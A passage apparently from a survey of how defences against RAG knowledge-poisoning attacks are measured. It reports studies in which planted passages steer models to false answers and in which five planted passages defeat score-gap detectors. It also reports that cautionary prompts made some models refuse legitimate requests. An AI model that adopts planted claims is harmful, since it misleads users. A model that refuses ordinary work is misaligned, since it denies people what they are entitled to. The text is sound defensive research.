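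Of the 256 answers, 23 had no valid citation for a main claim and four had only one supporting source. Another 85, or 33.2%, cited several pages that did not provide independent support, and 32 ignored a conflict among the retrieved documents. Only 85 answers passed every test. The figures come from one product, but they show how often several links can amount to only one independent source, even when the answer is right.

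Checking claims against their cited text automatically is difficult. One benchmark of 1,160 cases measures how often a model finds the exact point at which an answer fails, or recognises that it passes.

| Judging model | Correct result | Average tokens per judgement |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 86.6% | 13,437 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained for this task | 83.9% | 2,105 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, maximum reasoning | 76.0% | 6,939 |
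| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning | 59.6% | 1,238 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning | 50.1% | 7,078 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 38.3% | 3,725 |

More reasoning helped some models and harmed others. Training made a small model almost as accurate as the best one while using about a sixth of the tokens. The comparison probably favours the trained model, because its training and test cases were built the same way, though from different questions. The benchmark also leaves out cases on which human experts disagreed with the model-checked labels, so real answers may be harder to judge.

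Zhao and colleagues then used the trained judge to reward another model for better use of evidence. That model's average score from a separate judge rose from 2.83 to 4.19 on a scale from 1 to 7. Some of that gain may not be real. If all the support in the retrieved documents comes from one source, an honest answer cannot score above 3, so a higher score means that the judge made a mistake or that the model had learned to present copies as confirmation.

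The researchers state that their scale measures the use of evidence, not factual correctness. Like other methods that count sources, it can also treat two pages by one author as independent support.

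## How the scoring of a defence changes its result

Suppose the library installs a defence, and its website now correctly answers that a newspaper reported the opening in 1887, although a wiki page gives 1902. A test that searches the answer for "1902" would still count this as a successful attack, which can make a useful defence look worthless. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) notes that such string matching is common in RAG research.

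Dahal and Xiong measured this effect in *Prevented is Not Protected* (October 2026). They took 100 questions from each of HotpotQA and Natural Questions, planted PoisonedRAG texts, and had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, answer from five retrieved texts. They scored the same saved answers in two ways.

### Four answers to each question

For every question, the researchers saved four answers, one for each combination of corpus (clean or poisoned) and defence (off or on). The question, the attacker's target answer, the model and its settings stayed the same across all four.

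The two answers from the poisoned corpus reveal what the defence changed. If the model gives the target answer only when the defence is off, the defence has prevented a failure. If the model gives it only when the defence is on, the defence has introduced one. Let P be the share of questions with a prevented failure and J the share with an introduced failure. The net reduction is

N = P − J.

Comparing attack success rates before and after a defence gives only the net number of failures prevented. A defence that prevents 20 failures and introduces none therefore looks the same as one that prevents 40 and introduces 20.

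The two answers from the clean corpus give H, the change in the share of target answers without planted text. A good defence should not raise H. The sum N + H measures how far the defence narrows the gap between poisoned and clean retrieval, but it can mislead. On HotpotQA with one planted passage, the sum for TrustRAG was 12 points although N was 0. With clean retrieval, the number of answers containing the target text rose from 17 to 29 out of 100, so the gap narrowed only because the clean results looked worse.

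### Naming a false answer and endorsing it

The first scoring method counted every answer that contained the target text. The second counted only answers that GPT-4o-mini judged to endorse the target, without being shown which defence had produced them. The table gives both counts out of 100, with one planted passage. TrustRAG filters the retrieved texts and weighs the rest against the model's own knowledge. Keyword aggregation comes from RobustRAG. Dahal and Xiong adapted both defences to a common set-up, so the original systems might perform differently.

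| Defence | HotpotQA, text present | HotpotQA, endorsed | Natural Questions, text present | Natural Questions, endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 35 | 64 | 42 |
| Keyword aggregation | 60 | 34 | 42 | 20 |
| Warning in the prompt | 72 | 61 | 70 | 55 |
| TrustRAG | 60 | 11 | 46 | 7 |

TrustRAG had no effect on HotpotQA when scored by string matching, but it removed more than two thirds of the failures when scored by endorsement. The scoring method also changes the ranking on Natural Questions, where keyword aggregation is slightly ahead of TrustRAG by string matching but well behind it by endorsement.

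TrustRAG left the total number of matches at 60 because it prevented 20 and introduced 20. The researchers read all 40 of these pairs of answers and confirmed 16 of the preventions but only six of the introductions. In the other 14 introductions, the defended answer named the false claim but questioned or rejected it. The confirmed cases give a net gain of ten, whereas the judge's count fell by 24. Much of the difference probably comes from the 40 other questions on which the target text appeared both with and without the defence, because an answer can change from endorsing a claim to rejecting it and still mention it.

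The judge's verdict was uncertain for nine of the undefended HotpotQA answers and ten of TrustRAG's. Even if all ten were endorsements, TrustRAG's total would be 21, still well below 35, so the result would stand. People also labelled 100 answers from a sample weighted towards difficult cases, without seeing which system had written them. Of the 95 answers with a target answer, the judge's verdict was uncertain for 26 and matched the human label for 64 of the other 69.

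Fewer endorsements do not show that the answers improved. In a separate test on 200 clean HotpotQA questions, the judge could not decide whether 147 of TrustRAG's answers were correct. The answers were long, with a median of about 170 words, so comparing them with a short reference answer would not have worked either. It is therefore unknown whether TrustRAG preserved the quality of ordinary answers in this set-up.

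A bug in an early version of the code distorted one such comparison by saving only the first line of each keyword-aggregation answer. The target text appeared in 23 of 100 saved HotpotQA answers with one planted passage and 26 with five. When the researchers recovered the full answers, the counts were 60 and 91.

Replacing string matching with a language model does not solve the problem if the model applies the same rule. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* also used a language model as a judge, but told it to count any answer that included the target, and the ranking of defences stayed the same. The judge in *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) counts only answers that accept the false claim, and a manual review of 150 verdicts found 98% of them accurate. *DenialRAG* (August 2026) still measured attacks by strict string matching. In SearchGEO, Chen and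 colleagues counted a recommendation as an endorsement even if the answer hedged it with advice to consult a professional.

### From one planted passage to five

Dahal and Xiong also tested detectors that make the system decline to answer when the retrieved texts look suspicious. One checks for a gap between the texts' similarity scores, and another checks their spread. The researchers set each threshold on 500 clean questions so that about 1% would raise a false alarm.

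Each detector caught 59 of the 60 answers that contained the target text when one passage was planted per HotpotQA question, but none of 96 when five were planted. On Natural Questions, the gap detector caught 32 of 64 such answers with one planted passage and one of 92 with five. Changing the answering model to Mistral-7B did not help, nor did allowing far more false alarms.

The likely reason is that a single planted passage scores much higher than the other retrieved passages. In a set of retrieval scores such as 0.95, 0.71, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, the first stands out, but five planted passages that all score about 0.95 look alike. In the five-passage HotpotQA test, planted texts filled every retrieved place, so a detector that looks for a gap between scores had no gap to detect. A paper that tested only one planted passage could have reported near-perfect detection.

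The researchers also removed planted passages to find out which ones mattered. With one planted passage, 60 HotpotQA answers contained the target text. Of these, 14 also contained it with clean retrieval, so they would have counted as successes even without an attack. In 45 of the other 46, the text disappeared when the planted passage was removed. With five planted passages, at least one was enough by itself to produce the target text in all 96 cases.

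Another attack planted text meant to mislead only when combined with a genuine document. The target text appeared in 27 of 311 answers, but only seven of those depended on both the planted text and the genuine document. The TrustRAG defence stopped six of the seven but raised the number of answers containing the target text from 27 to 37. That count used string matching, so some of the 37 answers may have mentioned the target text while rejecting it.

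### Warning the model about its sources

In the table above, telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence unexpectedly raised endorsements of the false answer when one passage was planted, from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions. With five planted passages, the rate barely changed on HotpotQA (77% to 76%) and rose from 59% to 65% on Natural Questions. Uncertain verdicts cannot explain the two increases with one passage, which remain even if every uncertain answer counts against them.

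Other studies found that warnings help. Becker and colleagues added a sentence to every debating agent's instructions, saying that extra information might be wrong and that agents should check it against their own knowledge and the task. When all three agents had read the false passage, accuracy rose clearly in eight of nine combinations of model and task, by up to 0.18 under voting and 0.28 under consensus. When only one agent had read it, the gains were at most 0.10 and appeared in only some combinations. Under voting, the warning caused no statistically clear reduction in accuracy when the passage was true or absent.

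Chen and colleagues used a much longer prompt, based on guidance from the security organisation OWASP. The prompt ranks types of evidence, requires two or three independent sources for a claim, and tells the agent to treat web content as potentially hostile. In *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026), models with simulated tools received 196 false notices, for example about payments or changed schedules, and a user asked them to act. The next table shows how often models followed the false text.

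| Study and model | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% |
| Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% |
| Chen and colleagues, MiniMax-M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% |
| Kanaan and colleagues, Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29% | 7% |
| Kanaan and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 53% |
| Kanaan and colleagues, Qwen3-14B | 99% | 97% |

The averages for SearchGEO hide large differences between attacks. On Gemini 3 Flash, the prompt cut the success rate of hidden false statements from 18.2% to zero and that of apparent agreement from 72.7% to 54.5%. The success rate of the citation chain rose from 65.9% to 68.2%, a difference of one question. The pages planted in this attack can look like the independent sources that the prompt requires. In *SafeSearch*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models with one unreliable page per question and also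 concluded that reminders gave search agents only limited protection.

Several differences might explain why the warning backfired in one study and helped in the others:

- **Scoring** probably affects the size of the change more than its direction. Becker and colleagues measured accuracy, but two of their three tasks had only two possible answers, so more correct answers meant fewer false ones. In the study by Dahal and Xiong, the warning also increased plain text matches on both sets of questions, though the rise on Natural Questions could be chance.
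- The age and size of the **model** are a weak explanation by themselves. Llama-3-8B is older and smaller than the models in the debates, but a warning did help its close relative Llama 3.1 8B to resist false notices.
- In the debates, each exposed agent read one passage and could often work out the answer unaided. Dahal and Xiong's model had five passages and needed facts it may not have known. A general warning might then make it doubt the genuine passages as much as the planted one. Nobody has tested this.
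- **Wording** may matter most. Becker and colleagues told agents what to check the passage against, and the prompt in SearchGEO set out a procedure. Dahal and Xiong describe their instruction without printing it in the paper, although their code is public.

The instruction may also have changed the style of the answers. Without it, at least 16 of the 60 HotpotQA answers that contained the target text did not clearly endorse it. With the instruction, nearly all of the 72 answers that contained the target either endorsed it or left the judge uncertain. The warned model may have given one answer where it had previously discussed several, which would raise endorsements even if it relied on the planted text no more than before. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the number of answers containing the target also rose. None of these studies ran its warning on the other studies' models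 and questions, which would separate these possibilities.

Warnings can also make a model reject honest information. When Kanaan and colleagues gave Gemini 3.6 Flash legitimate notices, the warning cut the share of requests it carried out from 89% to 48%. This 41-point drop was larger than the 22-point drop the warning produced in harmful actions. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 96% to 78% on the same test. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) suggests a way to limit this problem. A model became better at telling true claims from false ones after it received a briefing on manipulation techniques and a reminder that persuasive language does not prove a claim false.

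Testing a model can also warn it, if the test asks the model to judge the planted text. Kanaan and colleagues normally had models rate a notice's credibility before acting, and without that step, harmful actions rose by an average of 15 percentage points. Even with it, the five models still carried out 27–99% of the false notices they had rated untrustworthy.

Some answers fall between endorsement and rejection. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) checked whether answers that cited or used planted pages added a caution such as "unverified". Sceptically worded questions made a caution more likely, but even then ChatGPT added one in only 53.8% of such answers and Gemini in 29.4%.

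### Thirteen attacks and seven defences

Results from separate papers are hard to compare because each paper uses its own questions and scoring. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran 13 attacks against seven defences under the same conditions. GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, both wrote and judged the answers. The prompt demanded a short answer without explanation, which gives the model less room to point out a false claim and reject it. The researchers also left out questions for which the unattacked system already gave the target answer.

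Seven of the attacks aimed at a specific false answer. The table averages their results.

| Defence | Natural Questions, attack success | Natural Questions, correct | HotpotQA, attack success | HotpotQA, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 14% | 91% | 6% |
| Rewording the question | 79% | 12% | 90% | 7% |
| Perplexity filter | 78% | 14% | 90% | 8% |
| Filter on embedding length | 78% | 14% | 92% | 6% |
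| AstuteRAG | 52% | 40% | 75% | 24% |
| InstructRAG | 50% | 45% | 62% | 25% |
| RobustRAG | 27% | 43% | 36% | 37% |
| TrustRAG | 4% | 71% | 7% | 59% |

InstructRAG is a prompt that tells the model to explain how its answer follows from the documents, judge whether they are useful, and fall back on its own knowledge if they are not. Dahal and Xiong describe their warning as a minimal version of this idea, so its moderate success is further evidence that the details of the instruction matter. AstuteRAG has the model write down what it knows and merge that with the retrieved texts.

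TrustRAG does best on both measures. Its 7% on HotpotQA is close to the 9% of endorsements that Dahal and Xiong's judge found with five planted passages, where string matching gave 32%. But TrustRAG's accuracy on HotpotQA was 59%, far below the system's 92% on the same questions without an attack or a defence. Zhang and colleagues found that TrustRAG's first stage often removed every retrieved text, even when none of them had been planted.

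The other six attacks tried to make the system refuse to answer. One of them, Phantom, failed in the benchmark's standard set-up because the search almost never returned its texts, so its results effectively show how the defences perform on clean documents. Accuracy on HotpotQA was 97% without a defence, 85% with RobustRAG and 59% with TrustRAG. RobustRAG also raised refusals from none to 13% of the questions. In a table of attack success rates, those refusals count as successes for Phantom, even though the defence caused them.

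The mix of documents affects the result as much as the defence does. When the researchers added five correct texts per question to the Natural Questions corpus, the success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG fell from 62% to 11%, and with 30 it fell to 3%. The strongest version of CorruptRAG still succeeded on 50% of questions with five added texts and 20% with 30. The added texts began with the question itself, which made them unusually easy to retrieve, so a real corpus would probably give less protection.

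### Measurements for a defence report

Each of the following would have exposed a problem described above:

- **All four answers to each question**, with prevented and introduced failures counted separately. TrustRAG's unchanged total of 60 concealed 40 changed answers.
- **Endorsement, mention and uncertainty as separate counts**, with a human check of the judge. Otherwise an answer that corrects a false date counts as a success for the attacker.
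- **Correct answers and refusals on clean documents.** Without these, RobustRAG's refusals look like the work of an attack, and TrustRAG's habit of removing honest texts goes unnoticed.
- **Legitimate requests alongside harmful ones**, if the model can act. Gemini 3.6 Flash became safer partly by refusing ordinary work.
- **Several numbers of planted passages at one fixed threshold.** The score detectors went from 59 of 60 to none of 96.
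- **Results for each model and each attack.** An average reduction for Gemini 3 Flash concealed a citation chain that worked as well as before.
- **The exact prompts and the complete answers.** Differences in wording may explain why one warning backfired, and a missing part of each answer made keyword aggregation look more than twice as effective as it was at keeping the target text out.
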